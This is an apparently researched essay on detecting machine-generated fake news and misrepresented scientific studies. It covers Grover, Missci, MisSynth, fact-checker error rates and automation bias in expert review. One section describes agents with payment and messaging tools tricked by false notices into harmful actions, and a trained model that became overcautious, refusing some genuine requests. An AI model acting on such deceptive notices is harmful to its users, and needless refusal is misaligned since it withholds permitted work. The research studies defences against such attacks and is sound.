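Grover's detector classified articles by whether a machine or a person wrote them. In the experiments, every machine-written article counted as fake and every human-written one as real. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, was concerned that the paper might blur the distinction between real, fake, generated and human-written text.

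In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) separated the question of who wrote a text from the question of whether it was true. Stylometry is the analysis of writing style. They trained Grover's detector for several tasks, some about authorship and others about truth.

To test whether the detector could tell true text from false, the researchers had Grover answer questions about CNN stories and checked the answers by hand. One story reported that Argentina's president had called for dialogue with farmers, but when asked who had called for it, Grover named one of the president's opponents. Every answer was machine-written, so the detector could succeed only by telling the true ones from the false ones. In another test, the researchers added and removed "not" in *New York Times* articles, which reversed the meaning of some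 statements but barely changed the style.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the whole article machine-written? | 94% |
| Does a human-written article end with a machine-written sentence? | 95% |
| Is Grover's answer true or false? | 71% |
| Has someone reversed six statements in the article? | 65% |
| Has someone reversed two statements in the article? | 53% |

The detector could find one machine-written sentence at the end of a long article but could barely tell whether such a sentence was true. The 71% accuracy overstates its ability to do so, because false answers tended to be longer, and accuracy fell to 62% on short false answers.

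Earlier research had found that people write differently when they lie. Schuster and colleagues argue that a language model writes true and false sentences in the same style. On the question-answering task, a volunteer who could look things up had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the detector and 0.68 for a volunteer who had only the text. This comparison is rough because there was only one person in each role, but it suggests that checking facts against outside sources helps identify false sentences.

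Zellers and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, writing that their detectors relied mainly on patterns in the wording rather than on evidence, and they recommended work on checking claims. On the project's website, *Grover* (2019), they warned that the model was "not a panacea" and might do worse in practice.

According to *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), most work on machine-generated fake news since Grover had counted machine-written text as fake whether or not it was accurate. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) describes detectors that tend to make the same error, labelling machine-written text as fake even when it is true.

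A detector of machine-written text would be worse than useless for catching misread studies. Stella Immanuel cited the 2005 study in her own words in her video, so the detector would find nothing wrong. It could also flag an accurate summary of the Recovery trial if a doctor had used a chatbot to improve the wording. The author isn't part of Missci's model of an argument, where what matters is whether the premises support the claim. Length is also a problem, because Solaiman and colleagues' detector needed about 70 words to reach 90% accuracy and most fallacious premises are a single sentence.

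The projects also used their generated text differently. Grover's and PropaNews's articles were training material for software, and readers never had to see them. In Missci, the generated premise is part of the explanation meant for readers. Even if both older projects had succeeded completely, they would have shown only that generating falsehoods in the laboratory is justified, not that readers benefit from seeing them.

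Grover and PropaNews support the modest claim in the first Missci statement, that researchers can generate fallacies in a controlled setting for a good purpose. Neither tested the later claim that generating misinformation is "unavoidable".

### How well detection works now

Style has become an even less reliable clue since 2019. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey recent attacks and conclude that attackers can increasingly remove the surface features that detectors look for while keeping the deceptive meaning.

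Researchers now often ask a general language model whether a story is true, but this didn't work well at first. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024), people and models each caught about 60% of the fake news that people had written with AI help, although the models were much better at recognising real news.

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested newer models on 6,798 fake articles. Language models wrote and then polished the articles, most of which were based on claims that Snopes had checked. Some articles were entirely invented, while others distorted true information by altering small details, pairing a true claim with facts from another story, or making up a context for it. The table shows the share of fake articles that each model detected. The ranges cover two ways of polishing the text.

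| How the article was made | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.1 (2025) | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a topic alone | 10–12% | 64–67% | 90–92% |
| Built around a false statement | 29% | 88–89% | 95% |
| Imitation of a real article | 12–13% | 60–64% | 75–77% |
| True claim, invented context | 1–2% | 46–56% | 70–78% |
| True claim, mismatched facts | 2% | 43–47% | 63–66% |
| True claim, small details changed | 1–2% | 46–52% | 61–66% |

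GPT-4o accepted nearly all the distorted articles as real. The newest models in the test caught most of the inventions but missed many of the distortions. Those models are about a year old, and given how much they improved on GPT-4o, current models may well do better.

These figures don't measure false alarms, because every article in the test was fake. A detector that labelled every article fake would have scored 100%. Some of the distortions were also so slight that a reader might dispute whether the article was false.

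The pattern still matters for misread studies, which resemble the distortions more than the inventions. Gemini 3 Flash was worse at detecting disinformation when the articles contained additional true facts. Invented experts and citations made detection easier, probably because the model could recognise them as false. A misused real study contains no such clue. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 also did significantly worse on stories about COVID-19 and public health than on those about AI and technology.

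Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test could also help people who write fake news evade detection, by showing which articles get through, and that others could reuse the articles long after detectors have improved. Their justification, much like the one for Grover seven years earlier, is that researchers have to expose weaknesses before anyone can fix them.

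## Does detection research need generated fallacies?

When Glockner and colleagues call generating misinformation "unavoidable", they could mean that a system has to write out the fallacious premise to explain what is wrong with a claim, that researchers need generated fallacies to train detection software, or that this material has to be public so that others can build on it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A system could write a fallacy for one reader without anyone training on it, and a laboratory could train on generated fallacies without publishing them.

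The evidence that detection research needs generated fallacies is strongest for training, but it is narrow. Generated examples help small models name a fallacy that someone has already written down. Models can often explain a misreading without stating the fallacious premise. No one seems to have shown that the generated fallacies must be public.

### Why fact-checking software accepts misread studies

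Automated fact-checking usually retrieves passages about a claim and then labels the claim supported, refuted or undecided. For MissciPlus, Glockner and colleagues tested this method with passages from the study that the claim misrepresents. They trained a language model called DeBERTa on each of three collections of scientific claims and then on all three combined, which produced four fact-checkers. These gave the right verdict on 82% to 91% of the claims in their own collections. They were then given 84 false claims with 510 passages from the misrepresented studies.

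The fact-checkers judged each passage separately. A claim counted as supported if at least one passage seemed to support it and none seemed to refute it. If they found both kinds, the verdict was mixed.

| Training data | Supported | Refuted | Mixed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 55.5% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| All three collections | 48.8% | 11.9% | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| HealthVer | 39.0% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 13.8% |
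| CovidFact | 36.9% | 12.1% | 51.0% | – |

The fact-checkers therefore labeled 37% to 56% of the false claims as supported. The CovidFact version looks best partly because it had no "undecided" label, which made mixed verdicts more likely.

None of them seemed to detect the reasoning gaps. When a passage contained the finding behind the claim, adding a fact that undermined the claim hardly changed their verdicts. If a passage contained only the undermining fact, their verdicts moved towards "undecided", much as they did for irrelevant passages. A fact-checker like this would treat the use of cell cultures in the 2005 chloroquine study as irrelevant.

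General language models also accepted more of the false claims when given the misrepresented studies. GPT-4 accepted 3.6% of them without the studies and 27.4% with them, while the share it called false fell from 68.3% to 34.1%. Evidence made much less difference for 100 true claims from other datasets. GPT-4 accepted 49.7% of those without evidence and 55.0% with it.

Newer models still have this problem. In the August 2026 test by Ghafoor and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted 7.5% of the false claims when it relied on memory and 16% to 21% when it had the study or passages from it. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 12.7% from memory and 27% to 49% when it had the study or passages, depending on the prompt and the evidence.

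A fact-checker has to work out what the study doesn't show, not just find a passage that resembles the claim. But it may be able to do that without writing an argument for the false claim.

### Explaining the error without writing the fallacy

The detailed prompt that made GPT-5 reject so many more false claims doesn't mention fallacies. It only tells the model to find the parts of the study that support or contradict the claim, or that the claim distorts.

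The explanations were often acceptable too, and about 82% of GPT-5's units passed. Each unit the judges assessed had to contain a sentence that counts against the claim, such as one about a biased sample or missing evidence. For hydroxychloroquine, this could be "the researchers tested the drug only on cultured cells". The unit did not have to include the false assumption that what works in cells works in people. A model can therefore usually explain a misreading without producing a sentence that an attacker could paste into a post.

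A correction can also state the assumption by denying it, for example "drugs that work in cultured cells often fail in people". This tells readers what the claim assumes. An attacker could use the sentence only by reversing it.

Writing the fallacious premise may still help the model itself, as it seemed to help GPT-4 name the fallacy class. But a system could use the premise as an intermediate step and show readers only the correction.

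### False alarms when most claims are true

A model asked to look for fallacies tends to find them in true claims too. This happened in the MissciPlus experiments even when the prompt allowed models to answer that a claim involved no fallacy.

In a feed where 100 of every 1,000 posts citing a study misrepresent it, the three models that Glockner and colleagues tested would produce roughly these warnings:

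| Model | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Correct warnings | Mistaken warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 87.7% | 78.3% | 88 | 705 | 11% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99 | 894 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 92.3% | 85 | 831 | 9% |

The last column comes from the formula

share correct = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)),

where *π* is the share of posts that are misleading, *s* is the share of misleading posts that the model flags, and *f* is the share of fair posts that it flags. For Llama 3, this is 0.0877 / (0.0877 + 0.7047), or about 0.11.

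Flagging posts at random would be right 10% of the time, so these warnings are almost useless. GPT-3.5 would do slightly worse than chance. If Llama 3 still caught as many misleading posts, it would have to flag fewer than 10% of the fair ones for half of its warnings to be correct, and only about 1% for nine in ten to be correct.

The example is rough because the true claims came from different datasets and had only one passage of evidence each. All three models are old, and GPT-4 was not tested. Ghafoor and colleagues tested newer models but included no true claims, so their results don't show how many true claims GPT-5 would reject with the detailed prompt.

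Training on more fallacies may not fix the problem. Singh and colleagues argue that fallacy datasets lack sound arguments that resemble fallacies. Citing a climatologist about the climate is reasonable, while citing a talk-show host on the same subject is a fallacious appeal to authority. A detector has to tell these apart, but it has few such sound arguments to learn from. Two annotators examined 183 texts from the "valid" or "none" categories of four datasets and found only three sound arguments that followed the same pattern as one of the fallacies.

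The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write such arguments. A classifier that had flagged 16.6% of the valid comments in one dataset flagged 58.9% of Gemini's arguments. Another classifier, which they trained on Reddit comments, flagged 5.7% of the valid comments and 62.0% of Gemini's arguments. Three general language models also tended to react to the pattern of an argument without judging whether the argument was sound.

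For misread studies, the missing examples would be fair claims based on limited evidence. An example is the claim that chloroquine's effect in cell cultures was a reason to test it in animals. Generated text could help, since people don't often write suitable examples and researchers have trouble finding them. The text would consist of sound arguments, which are less useful than fallacies for spreading falsehoods.

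### How MisSynth trains on generated fallacies

The most direct evidence that generated fallacies help with training comes from MisSynth, the method that Poliakov and Shvai developed for Missci. They started with the false claims in a small part of the dataset reserved for development and used a separate part for testing. The method has four steps:

1. A program downloads the paper behind each claim and cuts it into overlapping pieces of 512 characters.
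2. It represents the claim and every piece as a list of numbers that reflects their meaning, then selects the five pieces closest to the claim. It searches only the cited paper, so the new fallacies stay tied to that study.
3. GPT-5 receives these pieces along with the claim, the accurate premise, the fallacies that the annotators recorded and the list of nine classes. For each claim, it writes 30 new fallacies, each with a publication context, a fallacious premise and a class. It also writes 15 new pairs of claims and accurate premises.
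4. A smaller model trains on these examples. It reads the claim, the accurate premise, the context and the fallacious premise, and has to answer with the class.

The training is cheap because it leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small correction to some of its tables of numbers. This technique is called low-rank adaptation. If *W₀* is one of the original tables, the adapted version is

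*W* = *W₀* + (*α*/*r*)*AB*,

where *A* and *B* are much smaller tables, *r* sets their size and *α* is a fixed scaling factor. Poliakov and Shvai used *r* = 8. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about 66,000 numbers, not 16.8 million. They ran all the training on a laptop.

These are the models' F1 scores:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.218 | 0.681 |
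| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 0.334 | 0.711 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.377 | 0.691 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 0.550 | 0.705 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.553 | 0.718 |

All five models improved, to similar final scores. To check whether the content of the fallacies mattered, Poliakov and Shvai replaced the contexts and premises with meaningless filler text but kept the right answers. Phi-4's score fell from 0.550 to 0.512 after training on this text. It rose to 0.622 after training on the same number of meaningful examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

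The filler test is a good control, but the researchers ran it only on Phi-4, which already did fairly well. LLaMA 3.1 gained much more, and part of its gain could come from learning to give an answer in the expected form.

The final scores may also be a little too high because Poliakov and Shvai chose the amount of training data and the model that wrote it by comparing scores on the test set. Phi-4 scored from 0.621 to 0.705 depending on which model had written its training examples. More data didn't always raise the score. Phi-4 scored 0.690 after training on 2,344 examples written by o4-mini, but 0.647 after training on 2,984.

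More importantly, Poliakov and Shvai did not report how well a model would do if it trained only on the development set's 96 real examples, which they used to monitor training. MisSynth therefore shows that generated fallacies are useful, but not that they are better than a small number written by people.

Some of the generated material isn't misleading. One study in the dataset found lasting immune memory in people who had recovered from COVID-19. A published example for this study includes a generated claim that it would be premature to draw firm conclusions about how long immunity lasts. This is a fair conclusion from its accurate premise, which is that there is still little data on protective immunity.

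MisSynth also tests a much easier task than detecting a misread study. The model receives the fallacious premise and only has to classify it, and it never has to recognise a sound argument. Real posts usually leave that premise out, so in practice a person or another model would first have to supply it.

Training also did not help with every class of fallacy. LLaMA 2 got worse at recognising false equivalence, which accounts for two of the three errors in the hydroxychloroquine argument. All these results come from a single benchmark.

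### Generated examples of other fallacies

Glockner and colleagues cite *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators* (Alhindi, Muresan and Nakov, 2023) as a precedent. Alhindi's team had GPT-3.5 write examples of fallacies that were rare in five existing datasets. They added these to the original training data for T5, a smaller language model, and tested whether it got better at naming fallacies.

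The most useful generated examples generally came from prompts that showed GPT-3.5 one real example and asked for one new one. With five real examples in the prompt, the new ones tended to copy the originals more closely and were less varied. These are T5's F1 scores with the one-example prompts:

| Dataset | Source of the fallacies | Original data only | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
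| Logic | Educational websites | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Argotario | A game about arguments | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Propaganda | News articles | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Climate | News about climate change | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Covid | COVID-19 misinformation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Scores rose on every dataset, which makes it less likely that the MisSynth results are specific to Missci. But the largest gain was on Logic, where many fallacies are textbook examples. T5 still did badly on COVID-19 misinformation, the subject closest to Missci's. GPT-3.5's examples also resembled the originals less closely in the Climate and Covid datasets than in Logic and Argotario.

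The extra examples helped a lot with some fallacies but not others. In news articles, T5's score for whataboutism, which answers a criticism with a counter-accusation, rose from 0 to 0.63, while its score for the straw man fallacy stayed at 0. A straw man misrepresents someone else's argument, so a model may not be able to recognise it without seeing the original argument. Similarly, recognising that a study has been misread requires looking at the study, however many examples of the fallacy are available. The scores for rare fallacies are unreliable because some had only two to five examples in the test data.

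Alhindi and colleagues did not test whether T5 could separate fallacies from sound arguments. They also tested it only on the kinds of text in its training data, so it could perform worse on a new topic or type of source.

### From synthetic to real misinformation

Synthetic data, or training examples written by a model, is useful for detection only if detectors trained on it also work on real cases. PropaNews had some success with human-written disinformation, but its detectors remained weak. A more recent experiment had better results with a different kind of deception.

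In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that can make payments, send messages and change calendars. A false notice could trick such an assistant into doing something harmful. The researchers trained two models to refuse to act on 249 generated false notices and to act correctly on 249 genuine ones. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on genuine notices only.

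They then tested the models on 204 real cases adapted from scam text messages and fact-checked claims. In some tests, the model first had to rate how credible the message was. The table shows how often the models took the harmful action:

| Model and test | No extra training | Genuine notices only | False and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
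| Llama 3.1 (8B), no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Training on invented cases clearly helped the models resist real ones when they had to rate the message first. The protection was weaker without the rating, and Llama's results then varied so much between training runs that the benefit is uncertain. Gemma also became too cautious in the tests with ratings, carrying out 83.9% of genuine requests, compared with 99.3% for the copies trained only on genuine notices.

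Unlike misread studies, scam messages usually tell the recipient to do something. Kanaan and colleagues also had a genuine notice to match every false one, which trained the models to tell the two apart. Missci has no equivalent pairs. Because Kanaan's team didn't train any models on real attacks, their experiment shows that generated examples can work but not that they are necessary.

In a separate test, adding generated examples and refutations to a warning about misinformation did not make it more effective. The researchers put the warning in the prompts of five models. On its own, it reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of them.

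Kanaan and colleagues also found that models asked for misinformation don't always produce it. They had models write misleading news-like texts and kept the ones that another model rated as credible and likely to be shared. Two people checked 150 of these texts and judged 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, eight misleading and none clearly false. Training a detector on such texts as examples of falsehood would teach it to reject a lot of accurate information. The researchers had to write separate instructions to get the false notices they needed.

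Detectors may need to train on some machine-written text because attackers use it. Wei and colleagues report that detectors become more robust after training on misinformation that a model wrote or reworded. But rewording existing text may be enough for some purposes. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) describes detectors that rely on superficial clues, such as whether a text sounds positive. It proposes adding paraphrases, summaries and emotionally neutral versions to the training data, which doesn't require a model to invent new fallacies.

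### What could replace generated fallacies?

Professional fact-checks are the most obvious alternative. Their writers have usually read the study, and they describe errors that people have actually made. But fact-checks are slow to produce, and turning them into training data takes more work. Glockner and colleagues give the resulting shortage as a reason to explore synthetic data. Using human-written fallacies also wouldn't remove the risk of misuse, because an annotator's sentence about the human body consisting of cells is as easy to copy as GPT-5's.

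Labels avoid this problem because they contain no argument to copy. The fallacy class alone is a poor label, since it doesn't identify the error. Marking the passages that undermine a claim, as the annotators did for MissciPlus, would be more useful. A system trained on such labels could show readers the passage about cell cultures without writing a fallacious premise. The dataset's 114 arguments are not much for training, but fact-checkers could mark more passages as part of their normal work.

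Researchers can also give a general model better instructions. *Follow My Lead* (2025) found that just defining the fallacies doesn't help models much, but breaking the definitions into a series of yes-or-no questions improves their performance substantially. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) had language models extract patterns of reasoning from an existing dataset and used those patterns to classify fallacies. Neither approach needs a new collection of generated fallacies for training.

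Larger models may need less help in the first place. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fallacious arguments could talk models out of correct answers. One false claim was that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which an argument might support by pointing out that sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The researchers used only cases where the model knew the right answer and did not accept the false claim when it was presented without an argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments.

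On average, Llama 3.1 resisted in 59.8% of cases with 8 billion parameters, 70.4% with 70 billion and 77.2% with 405 billion. Size was not the only factor. On one group of questions, DeepSeek-V3 resisted in 90% of cases and the largest Llama model in 70%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The arguments could also include invented facts, so some failures may have been due mainly to those rather than to the fallacies.

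Shen and colleagues needed generated fallacies for this test because they wanted ten different fallacious arguments for each of 1,952 false claims, to see which kinds of fallacy were most effective. People don't write such matched sets unprompted, and hiring writers to produce the dataset's 19,492 arguments would have been expensive. Generating fallacies therefore seems easier to justify for testing than for training, although testing how models respond to fallacies doesn't show how well they detect misread studies.

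The main advantage of training on generated fallacies is probably their low cost. A fact-checking organisation might want a small model that it can run on its own computers, and MisSynth is a cheap way to improve one. An organisation that can use a strong general model may gain more from better instructions and a set of sound arguments to test it on.

### Does the material have to be public?

Even when generated fallacies are useful, researchers may not need to publish them. Poliakov and Shvai released their 901 generated fallacies and printed the prompts. They acknowledged that malicious actors could use the data to spread health misinformation more effectively, but did not explain why it had to be public. Alhindi and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also made their data public. Kanaan and colleagues plan to publish their test procedure and analysis code, but to share the false notices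 only with researchers who ask.

Open data does make follow-up work easier. Poliakov and Shvai built on Missci, and Ghafoor and colleagues on MissciPlus, using datasets the original researchers had shared openly. But both groups could have done the same work with copies obtained on request.

Publishing a test set can even make it less useful, because the answers may then be in models' training data, as could have happened with MissciPlus. A private test set is more likely to show what a model can work out on its own.

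Researchers can often create training data similar to the original. Anyone with the MisSynth prompts, the cited papers and a capable model can generate new fallacies. Only those who want to check Poliakov and Shvai's exact results need the original 901 fallacies.

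## What can expert review of the outputs guarantee?

In the MissciPlus ethics statement, Glockner and colleagues write that nobody should treat the outputs as accurate "without consulting experts". Expert review can remove many wrong explanations, but studies of doctors and peer reviewers show that experts also miss many errors, particularly when a citation seems to support the wrong answer. Review also can't prevent misuse, because a correct explanation of a fallacy may still help someone who wants to spread the false claim.

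### Who checked the data?

Three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics, annotated Missci. Glockner and colleagues paid them €12.26 an hour and held weekly meetings to discuss problems. One of the biology students also merged the separate versions of each argument into the final one.

The medical expertise came mostly from HealthFeedback, whose reviews the students turned into premises and fallacy classes. Any mistake in a fact-check can therefore carry over into Missci. The students didn't have to read the studies, so they could easily have missed it if a fact-checker described one wrongly.

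Missci also assumes that the misrepresented studies are trustworthy. For 61 of the 184 arguments, at least one student found a reason in the fact-check to doubt the study, such as criticism, a retraction or preprint status. These are weak signs of trouble, and journals had accepted 16 of the 28 preprints by the time of the annotation. But if a study is flawed, an explanation that covers only how people misread it leaves out an important problem.

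To measure how often the students chose the same fallacy class, Glockner and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*,

where *Dₒ* is the disagreement observed and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if people assigned the labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. Across the 253 gaps that at least two students had found, alpha was 0.520, so they disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. If the classes were as common in these gaps as in the Missci test set, random labels would differ about 84% of the time. The students' labels would then have differed about 40% of the time.

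Two similar projects reported agreement of 0.47 and 0.52 on a related measure, so the students were not unusually inconsistent. The students had higher agreement (an alpha of 0.728) on the simpler question of whether a link led to a misrepresented publication.

The students also overlooked some gaps. On average, each found 72.5% of the final reasoning lines. If they had missed lines independently of each other, two students together would have found about 92% and three about 98%. In practice, people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so a second reviewer adds less than this calculation suggests.

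### When is a fallacy "correct"?

Two reviewers can choose different fallacies for the same claim and both be right, as with the claim about spike proteins and DNA repair. Missci also includes the claim that the effectiveness of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine dropped from 100% to 20%. Those figures concern infections, while protection against severe disease remained high. A person could arrive at the claim by treating mild and severe cases as equivalent (false equivalence) or by ignoring the result for severe disease (fallacy of exclusion).

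Missci accepts alternative fallacies for the same gap, and its 435 gaps have 550 fallacies in total. But the calculation of alpha treated each student as having chosen only one label, so part of the measured disagreement is between equally defensible labels.

The students couldn't list every possible alternative, so a model's answer may be right even if it isn't on their list. Glockner and colleagues point out that a class is clear only for a specific, written premise.

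An expert reviewer would do better to set the list aside at first and ask whether the premise would connect the study to the claim, whether the premise is false, and whether the study is described accurately, because these questions matter more than the name of the fallacy.

### Using a model as the judge

Human reviewers are slow and sometimes disagree, so researchers often use a model to judge the outputs. For Missci, Glockner and colleagues read 240 outputs themselves. For MissciPlus, they relied on a version of Llama 3 they had trained as a judge, which agreed with people 79.8% of the time.

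Glockner and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Judging by hand is very complicated because one generated premise can correspond to several annotated ones, and vice versa. Other researchers would also have found it hard to repeat the evaluation.

Such a judge is reasonable for comparing models. Some of its mistakes raise a score and others lower it, so they partly cancel out in an average, and anyone can run the same judge on a new model. The judge is poorly suited to approving individual explanations, because a website that relied on it for 100 decisions would get about 20 of them wrong.

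The judge also checks less than an expert would. It compares a premise with the students' version, so it can't credit a real error that the students missed, and it doesn't check whether the premise is medically accurate.

Human and automatic judgements can also be far apart, as the re-check of Qwen3-32B's explanations by one of Ghafoor's team showed.

### What would a review of MisSynth cost?

Poliakov and Shvai acknowledge in their ethics statement that no medical expert checked the fallacies GPT-5 wrote for MisSynth, and that malicious actors could exploit them.

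A reviewer would probably have found problems quickly. Poliakov and Shvai print three randomly chosen examples of the generated claims about immunity after COVID-19, and none looks false. One is that long-term protection depends on durable immune memory, and its premise is that immune memory is the source of long-term protection. The prompt was for "coherent" pairs of claims and premises, with no instruction to make the claims false.

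If a reviewer needs five minutes for each of the 901 fallacies, the review would take about 75 hours, or 150 with a second reviewer. At the hourly rate of the Missci students, one review would cost about €920 and two about €1,840. With specialists at an assumed €100 an hour, the costs would be about €7,500 and €15,000.

Five minutes may be too short, because a reviewer has to understand both the paper and the fallacy. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a trial in which journal reviewers without special training averaged 108.5 minutes per manuscript. At that pace, reading the roughly 30 papers MisSynth draws on would add 54 hours per reviewer, bringing the total to about 129 hours for one reviewer and 259 for two.

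If two reviewers disagreed on 40% of the labels, as the Missci students may have, they would also have to settle about 360 cases, which would take another 30 hours at five minutes each.

These costs are substantial for two researchers who trained their models on a laptop, but not prohibitive. A much smaller review would also have been useful. Checking 100 randomly chosen fallacies at five minutes each would take just over eight hours and would show, to within about ten percentage points, what share of the whole set was faulty.

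Reviewing every explanation is much harder for a system that comments on social media posts. Reviewing 1,000 explanations a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours and require more than ten full-time reviewers. Readers would also have to wait for each explanation while the post continued to spread.

### Do people notice when an AI explanation is wrong?

Fluent explanations can make people worse at spotting errors. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 non-expert crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Each judged 20 claims, which other people had based on Wikipedia articles and designed to fool readers.

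Participants without help were right 59% of the time, compared with 74% for those who read an explanation by GPT-3.5 and 73% for those who read passages from Wikipedia. Checking a claim took about one minute with an explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages.

Wrong explanations lowered participants' accuracy to 35%, from 49% with no help. With the passages, accuracy on the same claims was 54%. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests they didn't notice the difference.

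Si and colleagues also showed some participants two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. These participants relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages. Someone reviewing a misread study is probably better off reading the original paper than a second generated explanation.

### Do doctors do better?

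Doctors know more than crowdworkers, but they are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

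Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, versus 84.9% for doctors who got unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The trial shows that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore the recommendations weren't enough to protect the doctors from bad AI advice. It compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

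Experience helps reviewers, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
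|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the supposed AI gave them an incorrect suggestion. However, the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and reading an X-ray is very different from checking an argument.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

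The closest parallel to misread studies is an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from an AI system and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

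The system helped overall. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. But their willingness to follow the system depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

| | Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the AI's answer | Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the AI | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
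| No citation seemed to support the AI | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When citations seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, the doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supportive citations, so doctors who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's. Even so, the result is worrying if experts are expected to catch misread studies, because a misread study is also a real source that seems to support a false claim.

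The doctors judged the sources as the system displayed them. An expert who reads the whole paper may do better, though this takes longer. In the 2005 chloroquine paper, for example, the infected cells were in a dish, and a reader who misses this may think a sentence about reduced infection supports a cure.

### Does adding an expert improve on the AI alone?

Adding an expert doesn't always improve on an AI system's own answer, although the two often do well together. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials with doctors. In an early one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors with AI help outperformed doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

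Doctors can also make a good system worse by rejecting its correct answers. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that doctors trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones. Reviewers of fallacy explanations could likewise approve bad ones or reject good ones.

These trials measured diagnosis and treatment, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial on explanations of misread studies. Such a trial could give experts a mix of correct and faulty explanations, along with the original papers, and count how many of each kind they approve.

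### How many errors do peer reviewers find?

Peer review is closer to checking a misread study, because reviewers have to decide whether a paper's conclusions follow from its methods and results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They had inserted nine major errors in each paper. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

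Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough reasons to reject a paper. This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers found even fewer errors. Schroter and colleagues add that editors should be especially careful about errors concerning a study's context. Reviewers did similarly in an earlier experiment at the same journal, where 221 of them found about two of eight planted errors on average and 16% found none.

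Training made little difference in the 2008 trial, whether reviewers attended a workshop or studied on their own. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

More specific instructions can help reviewers a lot. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After online training, each used a checklist to search one manuscript for missing information, such as how the trial had assigned patients to groups. They caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, compared with 20% for the journals' usual reviewers.

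The comparison favours the junior researchers, because the usual reviewers had many other things to assess and nobody had asked them to work through this list. The junior researchers also raised more false alarms, correctly passing 61% of the complete items while the usual reviewers passed 77%.

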